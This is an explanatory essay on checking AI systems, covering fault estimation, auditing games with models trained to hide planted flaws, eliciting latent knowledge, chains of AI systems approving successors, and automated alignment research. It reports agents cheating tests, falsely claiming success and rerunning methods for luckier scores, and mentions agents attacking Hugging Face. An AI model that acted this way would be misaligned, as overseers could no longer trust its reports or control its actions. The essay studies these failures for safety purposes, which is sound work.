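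More consistent forecasters did better overall. When all ten checks were combined, the correlation between consistency and forecasting performance ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. The best single check, on conditional probabilities, reached 0.92 on one set of questions, while the negation test had a correlation of −0.36 on the other. The overall pattern is partly because stronger models do better at everything. But error rates on a general knowledge test correlated at only 0.38 and 0.55 with the same forecasting scores, so the consistency checks seem to have measured something more specific than general ability. The sample was a small group of models from 2024 and excluded those that forecast worse than chance.

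The relationship weakened when the researchers tried to exploit it. They built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted its answers to remove the contradictions. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the targeted checks, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Its failures on the negation test fell from 11% to 3%, but its failures on the two-event test rose from 59% to 69%. A designer should therefore keep a few kinds of check out of training, as with other tests.

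Comparing different judges' answers can also expose errors, but it can't confirm that the answers are right. If two experts disagree on 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions, one of them is wrong on each of those 20, so they can't both have more than 90 right. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) generalises this into an alarm that works without the answer key. It goes off when no possible key would let every judge reach a required accuracy. But if the experts agree on all 100 questions, they could still both be wrong on every one.

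### Estimating the faults nobody found

Two reviewers can also use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many faults they both missed. Suppose one finds 40 faults in a program and the other finds 30, with 24 in common. The second reviewer found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If she finds 60% of all faults, her 30 are 60% of the total, so the total is 50. Together they know of 40 + 30 − 24 = 46, so about four remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next.

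The estimate is uncertain even if the reviewers work independently. With 50 faults, the overlap would usually fall between 21 and 27 by chance, and the estimate between 44 and 57.

A more serious problem is that some faults are easier to see than others. Suppose a program has 100 faults, of which 40 are obvious and 60 are subtle, and each of two reviewers finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each finds 42 on average, with about 33 in common, so together they find about 51. The formula estimates a total of about 53. They would conclude that about two faults remain, when about 49 do. The estimate is too low because the same faults were hard for both reviewers, even though they worked separately. If they specialised in different parts of the program, the overlap would be small and the estimate too high.

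Two language models would probably make the estimate too low, since their errors are correlated. Reviewers who work in different ways, such as a person reading the program and a tool running it on random inputs, should share fewer blind spots. A third reviewer helps in the same way as the third plate, because three reviewers form three pairs whose estimates can be compared. If the estimates are very different, at least one pair is not independent. But a fault that none of the three can see doesn't affect any of the counts.

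### Planting faults on purpose

Another approach is to plant known faults in the work and count how many the checkers find. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed this for software in the early 1970s. Suppose a designer plants 20 faults, and the checkers find 15 of them along with 30 faults that were already there. They caught 75% of the planted faults. If they also caught 75% of the original ones, there were 40 of those, and 10 remain.

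People can measure a checker's false acceptance rate during her ordinary work by planting known faults in it, even if nobody knows the right answer to anything else she checks. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags. A company could similarly add known wrong answers to the answers an AI system sends for review. OpenAI used inserted faults to measure its program reviewer, CriticGPT.

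The calculation depends on planted faults being as hard to find as natural ones. If the checkers in Mills's method caught 75% of the planted faults but only 30% of the natural ones, the 30 natural faults they found were out of 100, and 70 remain. The most worrying natural faults may be ones nobody has thought of, so nobody would know to plant them.

Researchers apply the same idea to whole AI systems in an *auditing game*. One group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another group, or an AI agent, tries to identify it. In 2026 Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench, a collection of 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted flaws, such as a secret loyalty to a country. They trained the models not to admit to the flaws, then gave an AI investigator different sets of tools. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the investigator identify the flaws.

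How the researchers planted a flaw strongly affected how easy it was to find. Models that learned the behaviour from invented documents were easier to catch than models that learned it from examples, and more training not to confess made models even harder to catch. We therefore can't apply the success rate from one auditing game to a flaw that arose differently, as a natural one would have.

Players in an auditing game also know that there is something to find, so they have a reason to keep looking. In a real audit, the model may have no hidden flaw. If every model in a game has one, the game can't measure false alarms, so a fair test should include sound models. Suppose an audit catches 80% of flawed models and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. If ten out of 100 models are flawed, it would raise 26 alarms, and only eight would be right.

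A designer can make a test more realistic by using old faults that occurred naturally instead of planting new ones. She asks checkers who don't know about a fault to examine a version of the system from before anyone discovered it. The test still leaves out faults that nobody has ever found.

### When the system knows more than it reports

Faults are hardest to find when they corrupt the information the checker relies on. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the cameras will show and chooses actions that lead to good pictures. A thief, or the system itself, might put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. The people watching would still see a diamond, but the system would in some sense "know" that the diamond may be gone, because its prediction depends on the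 photograph.

The designer wants to train a *reporter*, a part of the system that answers questions about what the system knows. She can ask it whether the diamond is in the vault and reward answers that match her own. This would reward an honest reporter, which reports what the system knows, but it would also reward one that predicts what a person looking at the camera would believe.

| Situation | Person's label | Honest reporter | Reporter that predicts the person |
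|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond gone, camera working | No | No | No |
| Diamond gone, photograph in front of camera | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only the first two situations, both reporters get full marks. If the data also contain the third, the person labels it wrongly and the honest reporter scores lower than the other. Better labels help only in situations where people can find out the truth.

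Preferring simple reporters may not favour honesty. A reporter that predicts a person's beliefs needs a model of the person, but Christiano and colleagues pointed out that an honest reporter could be more complicated still. If the system's internal description of the world is very different from ours, translating it into words may take more work than predicting what someone would say about a picture.

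*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no feedback-based training method that examines only a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if every piece of feedback is correct. The paper defines an honest system as one that accurately reports its own beliefs, and a latent variable as one that the people asking can't observe. In its example, a system reads weather reports containing temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Its trainers have the same reports, which don't record sunshine, so their feedback can't depend directly on whether the sun was shining.

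"Certain" is an important condition. The theorem doesn't establish how often training would produce the dishonest reporter, and in practice that might be rare. It also doesn't cover methods that examine a system's internal activity, which much of the experimental work has used.

In 2022 Collin Burns, Haotian Ye and colleagues looked inside language models for a pattern that, as truth should, gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 100%. They needed no labelled answers, and using the pattern to answer questions was somewhat more accurate than asking the models directly. But a pattern that tracks people's beliefs would also pass this test, because a person also believes either that the diamond is there or that it isn't. In 2023 Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that adding a fictional character's opinion to the text often led the method to recover that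 opinion instead of the right answer.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) used planted errors. The researchers trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, using questions without "Bob" and their correct answers. On questions with "Bob", the best classifier recovered 89% of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the questions were also harder than the ones it had learned from. The models evidently represented the right answers while giving wrong ones. Planted faults may not resemble natural ones, however, so a classifier might not be able to read the truth as easily from a system that misleads people for some other reason.

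*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a more recent method, in which a model labels examples itself. The method searches for labels that the model can easily predict from one another and that obey simple rules, such as that two different answers to a question can't both be true. Training on these labels worked about as well as training on correct ones on tasks including checking mathematics and recognising common misconceptions. The method failed when the researchers wanted something arbitrary, such as a preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing in the model made that preference stand out. It therefore finds an idea that is already prominent in the model, which on questions that people can't judge might be either the truth or what people would say.

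As of 2026, nobody has a general method known to distinguish the honest reporter from the one that predicts what people would believe. A designer can still test for the difference by holding back some information. For example, she could train the reporter on labels from people who see footage from four cameras, then use a fifth camera to find cases in which that footage was misleading. A reporter that predicts what people with four cameras would believe will fail in those cases, provided it never learned about the fifth. The test can't cover cases in which the fifth camera's footage is misleading too.

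## Systems that build and check their successors

A person questioning a far more capable system may be unable to tell an honest report from one that repeats what she would have believed anyway. Some AI researchers hope to avoid such a large gap by having each AI system help people build and assess another that is only slightly more capable, which would then help with the next.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) criticises a plan of this kind. In the plan, people first satisfy themselves that an initial system, Agent 0, is safe. Many copies of it then join human researchers in *alignment research*, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. Together they produce an *overall safety assessment* of its successor, Agent 1, a single estimate of how likely Agent 1 is to be safe, based on all the evidence.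 If the estimate is high enough, Agent 1 helps to assess Agent 2, and so on. People do most of the judging at first and hand over more of it as the agents improve.

Companies already use AI to build AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request, while a person supervised and approved the result.

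### How faults build up

Suppose each hand-over has a 2% chance of introducing an undetected fault. Over 20 hand-overs, the chance of at least one such fault is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. Taking smaller steps helps only if the risk per step falls faster than the number of steps rises. Forty hand-overs with a 1% risk each also give a 33% chance of a fault, while 40 with a 0.5% risk each give 18%.

This calculation assumes that faults are never repaired, but a later system might find a fault that an earlier one missed. Suppose a sound system still has a 2% chance of producing a faulty successor, and a faulty system has a 50% chance of producing a sound one. If *x* is the chance that the current system is faulty, the chance for the next one is 0.5*x* + 0.02(1 − *x*). As the chain grows, this approaches 0.02/0.52, or about 4%.

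| Chance of repairing an existing fault at each hand-over | Current system faulty after 20 hand-overs | After 100 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 87% | 100% |
| 10% | 15% | 17% | 17% |
| 50% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The plan therefore depends much more on keeping faults detectable than on making every hand-over perfect. An average repair rate can also be misleading if some faults are never repaired. Suppose that no system in the chain can detect one in ten of the new faults. These undetectable faults arise at only 0.2% of hand-overs, but they accumulate. The chance that the current system has one is 4% after 20 hand-overs and 18% after 100, while the chance that it has a detectable fault stays at about 3.5%.

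Some faults make themselves harder to detect. Ken Thompson's compiler passed its hidden backdoor on to every new copy of itself, and an AI system could do something similar without intending to deceive. If it has a mistaken idea of honest behaviour, it may train its successor to behave that way and then approve the result. Keeping the changes between a system and its successor small doesn't help in this case, because the system doing the checking has the same mistaken idea.

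### Why a system can't prove its own proofs trustworthy

A proof that every successor is safe would remove the need to catch faults later. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies whether a system could produce such a proof. Its "tiling" agents approve successors very similar to themselves, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose a system acts only when it has proved that the action is safe, and it must decide whether to approve a successor that follows the same rule. The obvious argument for approval is that the successor will act only on a proof of safety, and that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. The first claim follows from the successor's design. To establish the second, the system must prove that its own method of proof, which the successor shares, never leads to a false conclusion.

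A consistent formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic and reason about its own proofs can't prove that those proofs are trustworthy in general. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By the theorem, if a system with those abilities can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. A system that could prove all its own proofs trustworthy could prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1". It could then prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

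Löb's argument uses a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *L* has a proof, then *P*". Kurt Gödel had shown how to construct sentences that refer to their own provability. Löb assumes that the system can prove that *P* is true if *P* has a proof.

1. Suppose *L* has a proof. Since *L* is equivalent to "if *L* has a proof, then *P*", that statement has a proof too.
2. The system can also prove that *L* has a proof, by checking the proof step by step.
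3. Combining these gives a proof of *P*, so by the assumption *P* is true.
4. The system can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, which proves "if *L* has a proof, then *P*". But this is equivalent to *L*, so *L* now has a proof, and *P* follows.

The approval can fail even when nothing is wrong with the successor. A version of the theorem also covers reasoners with limited time and memory, so the obstacle isn't unique to idealised machines.

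Checking all the successor's actions in advance would avoid the problem, but a system usually can't predict what a more intelligent one will do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on this difficulty, which they called "Vingean reflection". The initial system has to reason about its successors in general terms, but Löb's theorem prevents it from trusting them in general.

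### Ways around the theorem

A system can prove that a proof system weaker than its own is trustworthy. It could therefore approve a successor that uses the weaker proof system, and that successor could approve one that uses a still weaker system. If the first proof system is 20 levels above the weakest, this allows 20 hand-overs. But each successor can prove less than the one before, and the plan needs successors that can do more.

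Another reply is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. He didn't show that such agents would trust their successors. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them after more calculation. In the long run, a logical inductor trusts its later estimates. Roughly, if it learned only that it would later give a statement a probability above 80%, it would give that statement at least about 80% now.

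This self-trust resembles a person's confidence that tomorrow's careful calculation will be better than today's guess. But the guarantee includes no deadline for the trust to develop, and it applies to later stages of the same method, not to a redesigned successor. Demski and colleagues sketch some first results for agents that choose actions by their expected value and approve agents like themselves.

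A system can also check its successor's results one at a time. Löb's theorem limits a system's trust in proofs it hasn't seen, but the system can still check a proof it has been given, as a proof assistant's kernel does with proofs from untrusted authors. This works as long as every important result comes with a proof or certificate that the older system can follow. A successor's research plan, or its opinion of another AI's honesty, will seldom come with either.

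Companies today approve new models based on experiments and people's judgement of the results, not on proof. Löb's theorem rules out one way to be certain about successors, but it doesn't show that these methods will fail.

### Research errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues argue that these ordinary methods could lead researchers to approve a dangerous system by mistake. They assume that the agents aren't *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. They also set aside the case where nobody finds a way to make the next system safe, because people would then at least know they had failed.

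The argument starts from the safety assessment, which has to be accurate as well as reassuring. Producing it involves tasks that have no clear marking scheme and that people systematically misjudge. One such task is deciding what an experiment shows about a system's behaviour in use. Researchers can't put a powerful system in a position to cause a disaster and see whether it does, so they measure substitutes, such as its answers on honesty tests or patterns in its internal activity. Someone then has to judge how far those results apply to real use.

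Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether as evidence that expert judgement can fail in this way. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through this medium, until an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 changed physicists' minds. In most sciences, later results correct such errors. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research can't rely on this, because the result that exposes an overconfident assessment might be a catastrophe.

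This part of the argument applies less to weak systems than to very powerful ones. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the attack exposed errors in OpenAI's precautions without causing a catastrophe. Early systems can therefore provide some of the feedback that Bowkis and colleagues say is missing. They acknowledge that bad behaviour by current models is often easy to catch, but doubt that the methods used to catch it will work on systems more capable than people.

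They then argue that AI research would contain more hidden errors than human research. Training on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can produce so many studies that reviewers rush, and some of the agents' arguments may be too hard for anyone to follow.

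The paper's measurements support only part of this. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents often misreport their work, but they include only cases that researchers caught. Undetected errors are harder to measure, for the same reason that two reviewers can't count the faults that neither can see.

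### Ten studies with one assumption

An assessment can also be wrong when every study behind it was carried out correctly. Suppose researchers initially think a new system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. They run ten studies, each of which always gives a favourable result for a safe system and does so a third of the time for an unsafe one. All ten are favourable. If the studies are independent, the odds that the system is safe are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, to 1, which leaves a 0.002% chance that it is unsafe.

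Now suppose all ten studies assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is false. If it is false, every study gives a favourable result whether or not the system is safe. An unsafe system therefore passes all ten with a probability of just over 10%, and a safe one always passes. After ten favourable results, the chance that the system is unsafe is about 0.1/1.1, or 9%.

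| Favourable studies | Chance system is unsafe, independent studies | Chance system is unsafe, shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 4% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9% |

Ninety more studies of the same kind would add almost nothing because they rely on the same theory, just as more readings from the biased scale could not reduce its error. One study that tested the theory itself, and reduced the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, would reduce the chance that the system is unsafe to about 1%.

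The 9% figure assumes that a safe system always passes. Suppose instead that a working study gives a favourable result 90% of the time for a safe system and 30% of the time for an unsafe one. Each favourable result is still three times as likely if the system is safe, but ten of them now leave a 19% chance that it is unsafe. Even a safe system would pass all ten working studies only 35% of the time, so a perfect record suggests that the studies may be unable to give an unfavourable result. Such a record raises the chance that the theory is false from 10% to 39%.

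Real assessments are harder to correct because nobody knows all the assumptions the studies share, and comparing studies in pairs may not reveal them. For example, if two people each toss a coin and a third records whether the coins match, any two of the three results are independent, yet any two determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues add that the pattern of dependence among studies can change suddenly. If a new system learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable.

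It would be easier to combine the evidence correctly if an assessment relied on a few decisive studies rather than thousands. But if an agent chooses which studies matter, the assessment depends on its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing a summary of the key studies by whether a second agent can use it to predict the conclusions of the full body of research. They also argue that existing oversight methods, including debate, don't yet provide a way to combine many uncertain and related judgements into one probability.

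### The case for trying

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) accepts many of these difficulties but still thinks people should try very hard to make the plan work. Making very powerful AI safe may take an enormous amount of research, and human researchers are few and slow. If AI speeds up the development of more capable systems but not safety research, safety research will fall behind.

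Carlsmith also compares building a safe system far more intelligent than people with building an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He argues that the second can't be harder, since anyone able to do the first could do the second. People might also be able to do only the second without help, and then use that AI to help them do the first. So anyone who thinks people can solve the whole problem alone should also think this plan can succeed.

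Carlsmith's optimism depends on the kind of research. Some projects try to improve a numerical score, which is easy to check. Many others resemble biology or physics, where researchers disagree about what an experiment means but can usually run another to find out. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging this kind of work, but a much worse one with what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and long-range forecasting, where they can only think and argue about the answer.

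He therefore proposes to automate the experimental work first. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on oversight methods and on how models' behaviour carries over to new situations. The results would help people judge how far to trust an AI's conceptual research. He also expects companies to work on evaluation for commercial reasons, because they need it to automate other sciences.

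Carlsmith largely agrees with Bowkis and colleagues about where the danger lies. He grants that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine varied evidence into one estimate of risk, but he is cautiously optimistic that building the first trustworthy AI researcher won't require much new conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues are less willing to separate conceptual research from empirical research. For example, an agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviour to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what the model does.

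### What automated researchers have done

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested AI agents on research with a measurable result, as Anthropic's April study of weak-to-strong methods had. It covered ten failures, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train the behaviour out of a small model.

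Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one processor and could not copy answers from a stronger model. Its score combined three to five public tests and was zero if it failed to improve on any one of them. Another test stayed hidden from the agents. On all ten failures, the method with the best score also improved results on the hidden test. When agents optimised only one test, the improvement didn't carry over.

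Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety also spent up to eight hours each developing methods. They contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's other abilities too much to count. The agents could learn from such results and try again. The agents' best score was also picked from about 150 methods, so luck probably raised it.

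The check for damage to other abilities was fairly weak. It tested mathematics, general knowledge and following written instructions, and it reliably detected only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five, but no single drop was large enough to fail the check. If the changes had been independent and due to chance, all ten scores would have fallen only about once in 1,000 times. The changes weren't fully independent, since several used the same model and all used the same questions, but the pattern suggests a real loss that the ten separate checks missed.

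Chen and colleagues also tried something close to the plan, using a weaker model to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released version. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples. The 65% may overstate the gain, because Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on the same kind of audit.

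The researchers flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods in the main study as cheating. In most of these, an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. The agents and the monitor that confirmed the cheating were both Claude Opus 4.8, so the count could omit cheating that this model doesn't recognise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to the hard-to-judge research that worries Bowkis and colleagues. People had already identified the ten failures and written good tests for the agents to use.

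Agents did much worse without a score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The human researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

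The agents completed all the engineering without help, but their research judgement was much weaker. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, tested ideas on small or artificial datasets, and presented inconclusive results as findings. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software for running agents, had nearly all the same problems.

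Two papers are too few for a general conclusion, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues chose these reviewers because they had spent months on the question, whereas ordinary conference reviews are erratic. When one large conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A company that submitted 20 weak papers, each with a 10% chance of acceptance, would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

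In these two cases the faults were easy to see. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers through dozens of rounds. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The study therefore shows a lack of ability rather than the hidden errors that Bowkis and colleagues fear. Hidden errors become a greater concern as agents get good enough to satisfy their reviewers.

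### Delegating work one cannot do

John Wentworth (2023) argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* that the main obstacle is the person giving the instructions. In a comic sketch he cites, a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink, and the expert can't persuade her that this is impossible. Wentworth thinks real cases can be worse, because an ignorant client may hire someone equally ignorant, be satisfied with the result, and not try again because she doesn't know it is wrong.

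A commenter, Jonathan Paulson, replied that this "proves way too much", since the head of Boeing couldn't design a whole aircraft and most office work is delegated. Wentworth answered that delegation usually works because the product is fairly standard, or because experts can tell when another expert is doing badly even if the client can't. He mentioned that his uncle had paid for a custom app to track customers, and it was a mess. Another commenter, Simon Fischer, pointed out that people can see that software is slow and full of bugs without knowing how to program.

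A third commenter, DirectedEvolution, argued that a client can delegate work she doesn't understand if she can verify the result. President Kennedy didn't need to understand rockets to see whether astronauts had landed on the moon and come home. Louis XV could have offered a fortune for a smallpox vaccine, but nobody at the time had a standard way to test whether one worked. DirectedEvolution and Wentworth agreed that verification is the hard part of delegating alignment research.

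In most of the examples of successful delegation, the client can see when the work has failed. A safety flaw in an AI system is more like a security hole in the uncle's app, which he wouldn't notice until someone used it to steal his customers' data. A reviewer of Wentworth's post objects that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so a cautious client who takes small steps could still benefit from an AI expert. But the reviewer thinks a reckless company might ask its AI for advice and follow a reckless plan. Wentworth advises people to learn more about alignment themselves. He expects even partial understanding to help, because a client who knows more will notice more errors.

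### Stopping when people no longer understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose that work should continue only if the people responsible for it understand it. In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors choose a piece of research or software and ask those people to explain, without an AI's help, how it works, why they designed it that way and how they tested it. Between them, they must be able to answer questions on every important part. If they fail, work on that piece stops, and nothing that depends on it can be released until they show that they understand it. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything.

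This rule can stop a project before anyone has found a fault. It responds to the problem that AI can already write more than people have time to read. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also examined code submitted to open-source AI projects by 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's output rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for code with signs of AI use and to 46% for other code.

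These measures aren't strictly comparable, but together they suggest reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. Comments are also only a rough sign of understanding, since a reviewer may read a long, routine change carefully and have nothing to add.

A small number of audits can detect a widespread problem. If the people responsible would fail on a quarter of all projects, 17 audits chosen at random have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. A short clean record is therefore only weak evidence that failures are rare. After 17 passes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence.

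No company has tried these audits, so nobody knows how consistent auditors' grades would be or how much the audits would slow research. The required standard also leaves out the deepest causes of a model's behaviour, because no one in the industry understands them well enough to explain them. Developers could therefore pass an audit even if those causes included a hidden fault in the successor.

Researchers can also understand a study without noticing that it is wrong. In the example of the ten favourable studies, they could explain every study perfectly and still believe the false theory on which all ten depended. The audits would be more useful against arguments too difficult for people to follow. A company that applied the rule strictly would have to stop at the first safety argument that none of its staff could explain, even if it was correct.
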